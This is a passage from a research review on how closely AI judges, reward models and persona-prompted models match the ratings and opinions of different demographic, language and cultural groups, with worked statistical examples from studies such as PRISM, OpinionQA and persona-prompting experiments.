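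Both studies suggest that AI judges resemble lay people because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences, but neither study tested this. One test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that experts supply the preference labels for one and crowdworkers for the other, and then compare their judgments.

AI judges can agree with experts on most examples. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) compared the combined judgment of several models with the majority judgment of three experts in each of four communities. The two matched on about 78% of 200 examples. With 50 examples per community, each community's agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study could detect only very large differences between communities. It also had no lay raters to compare with the experts.

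In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts, lay people and AI judges rated emotional support from chatbots on three scales. The AI judges agreed with the average expert rating (kappa 0.63 to 0.72) more than the average lay rating did (0.41 to 0.53). These figures don't show whether the AI judges were closer to the experts or to the lay people. The study also collected ratings rather than choices between responses.

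### Languages and countries

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human and 30,000 AI evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. People and AI judges agreed fairly well when choosing between two responses. They agreed less when scoring responses one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia, possibly because comparisons aren't affected by how strictly a rater uses a scale.

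Lower agreement in Odia could mean that Odia speakers have different preferences from the judge, or that the judge doesn't read Odia well. Better language training would help with the second problem but might not help with the first. Researchers could start to separate the two by giving the judge careful English translations of the same pairs. If its agreement with Odia speakers rose, poor comprehension would be a likely cause. The test would be imperfect, since translation removes any awkward Odia phrasing that the speakers were reacting to.

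Watts and colleagues found that the GPT-based judge favoured responses from GPT models. A bias like this lowers agreement with human raters most in languages whose speakers like those models least, so it can be mistaken for a difference between language groups.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows how much agreement can vary between communities. Five AI judges and representatives of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted each community's culture. For AmaXhosa stories, no AI judge's scores correlated significantly with the community's. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other moderately well, about as well as the Luo and Kikuyu raters did, so noisy human ratings probably don't fully explain the result.

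For Xichangana stories, the judges gave scores in the 60s, while the representatives' scores averaged 24.5. Studies rarely report the direction of a disagreement with a particular group, as this one does. If a judge overrated every story by the same 40 points, its choices between stories wouldn't change, but a developer who used its scores to decide whether the stories were good enough would release ones the community considers poor. The Xichangana raters also agreed with each other less than raters in any other group did, which limits how well any judge could match their individual scores.

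As in *PARIKSHA*, each community rated its own material. These studies can show that a judge is unreliable for a particular language or culture, but they can't separate the raters' preferences from the difficulty of the texts.

### Why the existing datasets don't settle it

PRISM and HUMAINE participants choose their own topics, so different groups judge different conversations. In PRISM, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants. If an AI judge agrees less often with older people, this could be because preferences between answers about elections are harder to predict at any age.

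Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using an equal number of each type of conversation per person. They also found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. One group, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People still preferred different responses when the question was the same. Comparing a judge with raters within such a group of prompts would be fairer, but each group would have few raters.

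Raters may also see different responses because of how researchers choose them. After the first turn in PRISM, both responses come from the model that the participant liked best, so each rater's earlier choices determine what they see next. HUMAINE ran a separate tournament for each demographic group and favoured match-ups between models that seemed evenly matched. This makes ranking the models more efficient, but two groups may see different pairs, and many of the pairs are close.

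Candidate responses can also be too similar to reveal a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set contained no response that reflected traditional values, or none that reflected "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. If a grieving user receives four secular replies, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one. An AI judge could then agree with both groups equally often, even if it would have rejected a religious reply that religious raters preferred.

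For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that reflected diverse values. In tests on PRISM's prompts, this produced more useful variety than sampling from 21 different models. They also used a GPT-4o judge to identify which of two responses better expressed a stated value, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on the survey responses. A model can therefore often recognise a traditional response when asked to. This result does not show which response it would choose without that instruction, which is what matters for an unconditioned judge.

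Agreement rates can also depend on how often each group calls a tie. In HUMAINE, people aged 18 to 34 called 9.7% of comparisons a tie, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over. If ties count as disagreements, a judge that always names a winner and matches 70% of decisive choices in both groups would have an agreement rate of 63% with the younger group and 61% with the older one. Leaving out ties removes this gap but discards a larger share of the older group's answers.

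The number of people in PRISM limits how small a gap between groups it can be used to detect. Suppose a judge matches about 65% of choices, and individuals' rates vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 people in each of two groups and about five opening choices per person, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about 6 points, which is larger than any of the three main gaps in *Whose Gold?*. With 100 people per group from Community Alignment, at 67 choices each, the margin would be about 3 points. HUMAINE has around 2,000 comparisons per group, which gives a similar margin.

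A precise result would still describe only the people who signed up. PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. Its "Africa" group represents English-speaking Prolific users from a few African countries. Petrova and colleagues weight HUMAINE's results to match census figures, which corrects for having too many or too few older people, but not for how a 65-year-old who does paid online studies differs from others that age.

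Community Alignment's shared prompts are the best available material for a first test. At least ten people answered each of the 2,582 prompts, so researchers could compare raters who saw the same four responses. They would have to use only the opening turn, because raters write their own messages after that. They would also have to combine many prompts, because a group that makes up a fifth of ten raters has only two people on each one. They would show the AI judge the same four responses in several orders, without telling it whose preference to follow.

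## Experiments that tell the AI judge which group to represent

If an AI judge matches a group's preferences poorly, a developer could try persona prompting, which adds a profile of the group to the prompt and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. The profile might be "You are 35 to 39 years old" or a line giving a race, gender or education level. If this worked, one model could supply labels on behalf of groups that are hard or expensive to recruit.

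Profiles change the labels an AI judge gives. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *How (Not) to Use Sociodemographic Information for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance. In the most extreme cases, adding profiles changed more than 80% of a model's labels, but rewording the prompt could change the labels on as many as 95% of texts.

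When a profile changes the model's label, the new label isn't necessarily more accurate. For two of the datasets, Beck and colleagues knew each rater's background and gave the model that person's own profile. With the profile, InstructGPT's accuracy at predicting the person's label rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. Sun and colleagues also found that profiles didn't reliably help.

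Beck and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 8 points on whole datasets, measured by prompting a model with many profiles and taking the majority vote of its answers. For five of the seven datasets, the profiles belonged to people who had rated a different dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from voting over many versions of a prompt rather than from information about the raters.

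### Scoring a judge against a group's full range of ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, by Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), is the most detailed test of profiles by group. The researchers had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the offensiveness of POPQUORN's comments, the politeness of its emails and the intimacy of about 2,000 tweets. They also had 43,402 human ratings on the same five-point scales, along with each rater's gender, age, race and education.

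They compared each judge with a group's full spread of ratings, because an average can hide disagreement within the group. Four men and four women rated one comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The table compares their ratings with the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave when told that it was a man or a woman:

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
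|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Judge with a woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men's and women's ratings both average 2.5, although the men chose the middle of the scale and the women split between its ends.

Occhipinti and colleagues measure the distance between two spreads with the earth mover's distance. If the probabilities are piles of earth, it is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the earth by one step counts as 1. To calculate it, add up each row's probabilities from left to right and compare the running totals. For the judge with the man's profile they are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 after the first four ratings. For the men they are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.12, 0.08,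 0.14 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.35. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, and the similarity score is

s = 1 − distance/4 = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91

Given the woman's profile, the judge scores 0.67 when compared with the women's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. It falls short of 1 mostly because it puts 84% of its probability on the lowest rating.

The effect of a profile is the judge's score with the profile minus its score without one. Without a profile, this judge would score 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both profiles helped on this comment.

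### Whom the judges match without a profile

Across the three tasks, judges that weren't told which group to represent came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated raters. Of the 23 models, 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to follow instructions. These scored on average 0.047 higher when compared with White raters than with Black raters. That gap is equivalent to moving about 19% of the judge's probability by one point on the scale. For the other 11, called base models, the gap was 0.089. Scores hardly differed between comparisons with men and with women.

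White raters outnumber Black and Asian raters in these data, and a smaller group looks further from a judge even when it holds the same views as a larger one. To check for this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and recalculated the scores. The gaps shrank, and some of the base models' gaps reversed, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White raters. This result is better evidence of a racial gap than a comparison of averages from groups of different sizes.

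The check doesn't remove the effect of disagreement within a group, and that disagreement may again explain part of the gap for Black raters. Two of the three tasks also reuse the POPQUORN raters, so the finding isn't fully independent of the earlier ones.

The pattern for education is less consistent. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high-school education or less.

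### A near-zero average with losses for Black raters

Adding a profile raised the average score of 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it raised the score of five, lowered it for five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was close to zero.

This average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought the instruction-tuned judges slightly closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education. They moved the judges further from Black raters, Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black raters, at 0.033 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.048).

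Most of the harm occurred on the offensiveness task, where telling an instruction-tuned judge that it was Black lowered its score against Black raters by 0.074. The drop was 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and 0.087 for Black women when the profile gave both attributes. Without a profile, the judges' scores against White and Black raters on this task differed by 0.023 on average, so the drop from the Black profile was about three times the gap it might have closed.

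On politeness, the researchers found no harm to minority groups. Larger models matched people better overall, but they didn't gain more from profiles.

### Too far, from the wrong starting point

Occhipinti and colleagues explain the losses by comparing how far each profile moved the judges' ratings with how far the group really differs from the average rater. The table gives both for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

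| Group | Raters' difference from the overall average | Shift in instruction-tuned judges | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned judges' ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the woman's profile raised the judges' ratings too. The researchers conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype about who takes offence.

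The profile did harm because most instruction-tuned judges already gave higher ratings than the human raters, and it pushed their ratings up further. Overshooting doesn't fully explain the harm, because a rise of 0.080 would have brought a judge that started at the overall average closer to Black raters' ratings, from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high.

Suppose all raters give a set of comments an average offensiveness rating of 0.300, and Black raters give an average of 0.352. A judge that starts at 0.360 is 0.008 above the Black raters' average. With the Black profile, it moves to 0.440 and is 0.088 above that average, so its score falls by 0.080. The measured drop of 0.074 is about this size, which suggests that many of the judges already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more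 the score fell (r = −0.93).

The same effect appears in reverse for politeness. The judges initially rated the emails at 0.38 on average and people rated them at 0.58, so almost any increase in the judges' ratings brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges in the direction in which the group differed from the average rater. For example, Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but the Asian profile made the instruction-tuned judges rate them as more polite.

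Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes any push that the two profiles share. These differences, calculated from the published shifts, show how well the instruction-tuned judges separated the groups from each other:

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, raters | +0.070 | +0.029 | +0.043 |
| Black minus White, judges | +0.106 | −0.048 | +0.047 |
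| Asian minus White, raters | +0.015 | −0.026 | −0.030 |
| Asian minus White, judges | +0.036 | −0.022 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men, raters | −0.003 | −0.004 | +0.029 |
| Women minus men, judges | +0.043 | −0.011 | +0.014 |

The judges got the direction of the difference right in six of the nine comparisons, and guessing would get four or five. On intimacy, they reproduced the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly. The profiles may therefore contain some information about groups, but nobody could rely on it for a new task without checking it against human ratings.

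### Base and instruction-tuned models

For base models, profiles improved the average match with every group. Eleven of the models came in matched pairs, a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning probably caused the uneven effects. The comparison can't show which part of that training is responsible.

It also doesn't show that base models understand the groups better. Without a profile, they rated the comments as more offensive than people did. Most profiles lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general. The Black profile barely changed their ratings, although Black raters differ from the average more than any other group in the table.

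Using base models wouldn't solve the problem either. Without profiles, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher on average than their base versions, and adding a profile raised a base model's score by only 0.014. None of the 23 models was among the largest commercial ones, which may respond differently.

The wording of a profile also matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five instruction-tuned models answer opinion questions and write self-descriptions as members of different groups. They introduced the profile as a direct instruction, as a description of someone else, or as an interview that already included the model's answer about its identity. The models produced fewer stereotypes and matched survey answers better when the profile used the interview format or only implied the group, with a name such as "Ms. Gonzalez".

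When Occhipinti and colleagues tried an interview format on their rating tasks, the effect of profiles on instruction-tuned models fell by another 0.020 on average and became negative for all 16 groups. A format that helps a model answer survey questions may therefore not help it rate offensive comments.

The ranking of groups also differed. In Lutz and colleagues' survey task, the models matched Black people best and White people worst when given the corresponding profiles. But two of the five models matched people worse than random answers did, so the best-matched group was not always matched well.

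### Estimating a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, are much more optimistic about AI judges. They ask the model to estimate a group average, such as the percentage of women who would find a comment toxic, rather than to answer as an individual woman.

The main dataset has 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people judged for themselves whether each comment was toxic. The share of each group that called a comment toxic is the correct answer for that group. Other people and a range of AI models then estimated that share without seeing the labels.

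The researchers split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average. Variance is how much individual estimates scatter around their average. Correlation is how much different estimators tend to err in the same direction. Only the variance part shrinks as k grows, because averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones.

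Suppose people's estimates for a comment are 10 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3 between people. One person's expected squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. For the average of ten people it is 0.01 + 0.012 + 0.0028 = 0.0248, and adding more people can't bring it below 0.022. Suppose an AI model is off by 15 points on average but gives nearly the same answer every time, with a variance of 0.001. Its expected squared error is 0.0225 + 0.001 = 0.0235, so one AI estimate is slightly more accurate than the average of ten human ones, even though the AI's bias is larger.

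For all three gender groups, the GPT models estimated how many members would call a comment toxic with less error than individual people did. The models' estimates varied less and were less biased. People tended to underestimate the number, and women's estimates for men were especially poor. Averaging repeated samples from the same model improved its estimate only modestly because the samples varied little.

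One AI estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This is because one woman's label is a very noisy measure of the group's views. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no answer will be off by 30 or 70 percentage points. The expected squared error of an average of k such labels is 0.7 × 0.3/k. For four labels, that is about 0.053, or a typical error of 23 points.

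An AI estimate can therefore be as accurate as four direct labels and still be off by 23 points. That is useful to a researcher who can afford only three labels per comment, but it is a low standard for someone who wants to know what a group thinks. With 20 direct labels, the typical error falls to about 10 points.

### Can the model tell groups apart?

Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 could match the average ratings of a pool of raters without predicting where groups would differ. Amin and colleagues tested for the same weakness. For each comment, they calculated the difference between two groups' average ratings and the difference between a model's estimates for those groups, then correlated the two sets of differences. A model that ignored the group would estimate no difference on any comment.

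For women and men, the best model reached a correlation of 0.34. People estimating their own group's views reached 0.27, and those estimating another group's views reached 0.35. None of the differences between models and people was statistically significant.

For men and non-binary people, human estimators reached a correlation of 0.31, while several models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, stayed below 0.08. At lower reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 did about as well as the human estimators. The measured differences are noisy, which limits how high any of the correlations could be. If the true share is 70%, an average of 15 labels from non-binary raters would typically be off by about 12 points.

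Amin and colleagues expect people to remain better than AI at judging groups that are rare in the training data, or so specific and cohesive that members' own experience is highly informative. They show that errors in AI estimates on DICES-350 rise as a group becomes narrower, from college-educated people to college-educated women to college-educated Black and Latina women. They also argue that some decisions need the affected people to take part, however accurate the estimates are.

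One weakness of that evidence is that the calculation treats each group's measured average as its true average. Averages from small groups are noisier, so errors would rise for narrower groups even if the model represented every group equally well. But noise alone can't explain the results, because some models' errors fell when the researchers narrowed Gen Z to Gen Z men with a high-school education or less.

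Asking a model to reason first didn't reliably improve its estimates and sometimes made them much worse. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B's reasoning addressed whom the comment attacked instead of how people would react to it. The model reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did.

Like Occhipinti and colleagues, Amin and colleagues compared models before and after their later training. For Gemma 3 12B, this training cut the variance of the model's estimates of women's views from 0.033 to about 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10. The trained models still had lower total error, but most of their remaining error was bias.

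### Profiles compared with a person's own history

Other researchers have tried to predict what a particular person would choose. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, GPT-4 received profiles of PRISM participants and predicted which of two responses each participant had preferred. It was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM and 63.5% of the time on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how certain it was. When it gave a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, it was right on 91% of the PRISM pairs and 80% of the survey questions. But these cases made up only 12% of the PRISM sample and 16% of the survey sample. Keeping only them would leave out most of the items on which people's preferences are hard to predict.

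The profiles may have had little effect on the PRISM results. When the researchers cut the profile down to the person's religion, GPT-4 was still right on 723 of 995 pairs, or 73%. They think one response was often so much better that the person's background didn't matter. On the survey questions, the same cut did lower accuracy, from 63% to 59%.

People aren't much better at this. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three people who saw the same profiles was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The profiles may not contain enough information, a problem the researchers call "persona sparsity". In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like.

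Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) tested whether a model could learn from examples how raters' backgrounds relate to their ratings. They combined five datasets with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the rater's ID number.

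When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographic information improved the predictions, but the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. When the test used new raters, neither kind of information made a meaningful difference. An ID can't help with raters who weren't in the training data, but a strong enough demographic pattern should carry over to them.

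Orlikowski and colleagues then split the raters by how common their profiles were. Demographics helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, and gave no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals. For example, if a dataset has only one Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her.

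### Learning from a person's past choices

If demographics reveal so little about individuals, a judge might do better with examples of a person's own choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or stay neutral. The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their choices aloud.

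The researchers gave four models up to eight of a person's earlier judgments and had them predict that person's choices on 60 other pairs. Some prompts also included the explanations or a record of the person's clicks and reading time. Without examples, the models were right 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Averaged over all the combinations He and colleagues tried, examples raised accuracy by only 2.8 and 1.4 points. The combination they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations, raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness, to 58.1%, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness, to 55.8%. Explanations helped most, while the click records often lowered accuracy.

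To test whether a person's examples help only by showing the model how the task works, He and colleagues replaced them with other annotators' examples. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness, so some of the benefit comes from information about the person. A similar control would be useful for demographic profiles. If a White profile raises a judge's agreement with Black raters as much as a Black profile does, the judge isn't getting useful information about the group from the profile.

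The gains are still modest. The method didn't significantly beat a rule that always predicts the person's most common answer, whether that is "neutral" or one of the two responses. On the 20% to 23% of items where someone disagreed with the majority, it correctly predicted their answer about 36% of the time, slightly more often than random guessing would. He and colleagues point out that a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong on these items.

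Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict. The correlation between how often they disagreed and the method's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The method therefore works least well for the people whose preferences a majority vote already leaves out. Annotators didn't answer the same questions again later, so the study can't show how many dissenters have stable minority preferences and how many are just inconsistent.

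### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the judges have to predict different things. Suppose 40% of Black raters and 30% of White raters find a comment offensive. The best guess for any individual is "not offensive", whatever their race, so a profile can't improve it. But a judge estimating a group's average needs to know which group, because the averages are 10 percentage points apart. Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that profiles don't help to predict new individuals is therefore compatible with real differences between groups.

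A judge that answers as one group member can also miss the spread of opinion within the group. If it gives 95% of its probability to "not offensive", it agrees with the majority of Black raters but leaves out most of the 40% who disagree. Amin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking directly for a percentage.

The studies also use different baselines. Amin and colleagues compare the AI with a few people, whose labels or guesses are noisy, while Occhipinti and colleagues compare it with the same judge without a profile. A model could therefore estimate Black raters' average better than three Black raters' labels would, and still get further from Black raters when its prompt tells it to be Black.

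The most optimistic and most pessimistic results concern different groups. Amin and colleagues compared models with human estimators only for gender groups. They had no human estimates for race, where the models' errors were generally larger for Black raters than for White raters. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, women and men gave almost the same average offensiveness ratings, and unconditioned judges matched both about equally well. The largest losses were for Black raters.

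None of these studies measured whether naming a group improves a judge's agreement with that group's choices between two responses. The two studies that used response preferences predicted individuals' choices, and neither reports results by rater group. A test would need response pairs labelled by several groups. For each pair, the judge would choose once without a profile, once with the target group's profile and once with another group's. Pairs on which the groups disagree would be the most informative, because when they agree, a profile can raise agreement just by correcting the judge's general mistakes.

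## Opinion surveys and reward models

Most raters in the datasets so far signed up for online studies or paid labelling work. Polling organisations try to recruit a sample that represents a whole population, then weight the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. If researchers can get a model's answers to the same questions, they can compare them with each group's answers.

### Turning a model's answers into a distribution

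In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the version of this method that later studies build on. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by Pew Research and calculated how 60 demographic groups answered each one. The resulting dataset, OpinionQA, is still widely used, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

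The researchers gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability of each option's letter as the next token. They excluded the "refused" option and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one. Then they compared these probabilities with each group's answers, using the earth mover's score from the persona experiments, where 1 is a perfect match.

The table gives the scores for a base model and for a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback:

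| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closer to people with low incomes, and the feedback-trained model was closer to liberals and people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the young, educated labelers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, although nobody outside the company knew who had labeled data for the production models. Labelers can't explain every gap, since all nine models, including the base models, matched people over 65 poorly.

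The feedback-trained model scored lower with every group because it typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability. That lowers a survey score more than it would an agreement rate. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options. A model that always gives the most popular answer has the highest possible agreement rate with members of the group, but its survey score is 0.67, compared with 0.83 for a model that gives each option 25%.

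### Which groups reward models match

A reward model is closer to the training process than a chatbot is, because developers train other models to maximise its scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) adapted the survey method to seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant.

Reward models give a score to a whole response instead of probabilities for its words. Elle therefore presented each survey question with one of its options as the response, repeated this for every option, and converted the scores into shares with the softmax function. Here is an invented example:

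| Option | Group's answers | Reward | Share after softmax | Share if all rewards double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 2.1 | 49% | 68% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 1.6 | 29% | 25% |
| Not much | 20% | 0.9 | 15% | 6% |
| Not at all | 10% | 0.2 | 7% | 2% |

Doubling the rewards lowers the match with the group from 0.94 to 0.81, although the options stay in the same order. A reward model's score therefore depends partly on how far apart its rewards are. This may be one reason Elle found that the choice of reward model affected the scores much more than the choice of group did.

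Elle's main results therefore rank the groups separately for each reward model. On 493 of the Pew questions, the reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

The seven reward models ranked the 60 groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.45 among regions, 0.42 among levels of education and 0.30 among ethnic groups. The findings about the South and education are therefore less consistent across models than the finding about income.

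Elle reports the differences between groups as ranks and charts, without a table of scores, so the exact size of the gaps is unclear. A group could rank last by 0.01 or by 0.10. In Santurkar and colleagues' table above, the largest gap between groups for one model is 0.06.

The ranking may also reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread. A reward model that can't tell four options apart, and so gives each one 25%, would score 0.95 with a group that splits 30/25/25/20 but 0.65 with a group that splits 70/20/5/5. A weak reward model would therefore seem closest to groups with mixed opinions and furthest from groups whose members mostly agree, such as people at the political extremes. Comparing each group's answers with an equal split would show how much of the ranking this explains, but Elle doesn't report that comparison.

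Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a group's description to the prompt in three formats. The effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most reward models matched the target group better without the description. The paper reports almost no statistically significant effects, yet its tests give p < 0.001 for all three formats. With thousands of comparisons, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. Santurkar and colleagues had more success steering chat and base models, but the gain was similar for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained.

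### An opinion is not a preference between responses

A reward model could match a group's survey answers perfectly and still rank chatbot responses differently from the group. A person who wants stricter gun laws may still prefer a chatbot that explains both sides to one that argues for stricter laws. Two people who disagree about guns may choose the same answer because it is clearer. Many preference labels concern recipes, code or emails, where opinions on policy hardly matter.

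Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured would appear in ordinary conversation. Researchers could test how well survey answers predict preferences by asking people a policy question and then having them choose between responses on that topic.

Elle's second dataset, PRISM, does contain choices between responses. The reward models' scores against all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and for most attributes their rankings of groups were less consistent than on the Pew questions. But each PRISM conversation has only one rater, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned individual choices into a distribution for a group. These results are therefore weak evidence of whose choices the reward models match.

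A reward model can also match a group's preferences for reasons other than who labelled its training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. They then had the reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher.

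The difference shrank during training, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more in these experiments. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. So if a reward model matches low-income people's survey answers, the cause could be its pretraining text rather than its raters.

### Bias towards the people a prompt describes

A reward model can also treat people differently depending on how a prompt describes them. In October 2026, Demir, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They used requests where the description shouldn't affect the answer, such as cooking instructions.

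A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept the responses that contained no words their software would swap between groups, so the text was exactly the same under both prompts. Then they scored each response twice with Skywork-Reward-V2, once under each prompt:

| | White minus Black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | +0.243 | +0.236 |
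| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

If two responses to the same prompt differed in score by 0.24, the reward model would predict that a rater picks the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time.

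Demir and colleagues divide the difference into two parts. The first is a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts, which is the average of the last two rows. The second is a bonus for responses scored under the prompt they were written for. This bonus is half the difference between those rows, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

The constant advantage has no effect on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with their average, so adding 0.24 to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. The advantage would matter if a developer kept only responses above a fixed score, because more responses to white and male prompts would pass.

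The bonus affects GRPO because it rewards a model for tailoring its responses to the person's race or gender when neither is relevant. In the researchers' experiments, ordinary GRPO training made responses more helpful but also increased bias. Their corrections slowed the increase in bias but didn't prevent it.

This kind of bias is separate from disagreement with a group of raters. No raters took part in the test, and a Black rater may well label responses to a prompt about a white person. The constant advantage can't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so it doesn't affect the reward model's agreement with any rater group. The bonus can change which response scores higher, but whether that brings the reward model closer to Black raters' choices depends on what those raters prefer.

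### Training on different groups' feedback

If groups label responses differently, models trained on their labels might also behave differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

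The researchers then trained seven small models separately on the ratings of different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of higher- and lower-rated responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 0 to 1:

| How the raters differed | Models compared | Difference in score |
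|---|---|---|
| Women rated responses as more toxic than men did | Women's feedback minus men's | −0.035 for toxicity |
| Liberals rated responses as less emotionally aware than conservatives did | Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | +0.049 for emotional awareness |
| White people rated responses as less emotionally aware than Black people did | White people's feedback minus Black people's | +0.046 for emotional awareness |

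The differences in labels carried through to the models' behaviour, but the effects were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

Black and conservative raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their feedback scored lower. In all three comparisons, the group that rated responses more harshly produced the higher-scoring model. One possible explanation is that generous raters accept more mediocre responses as good examples. This would require them to be more generous to some responses than to others, because raising every rating equally would not change how the responses rank.

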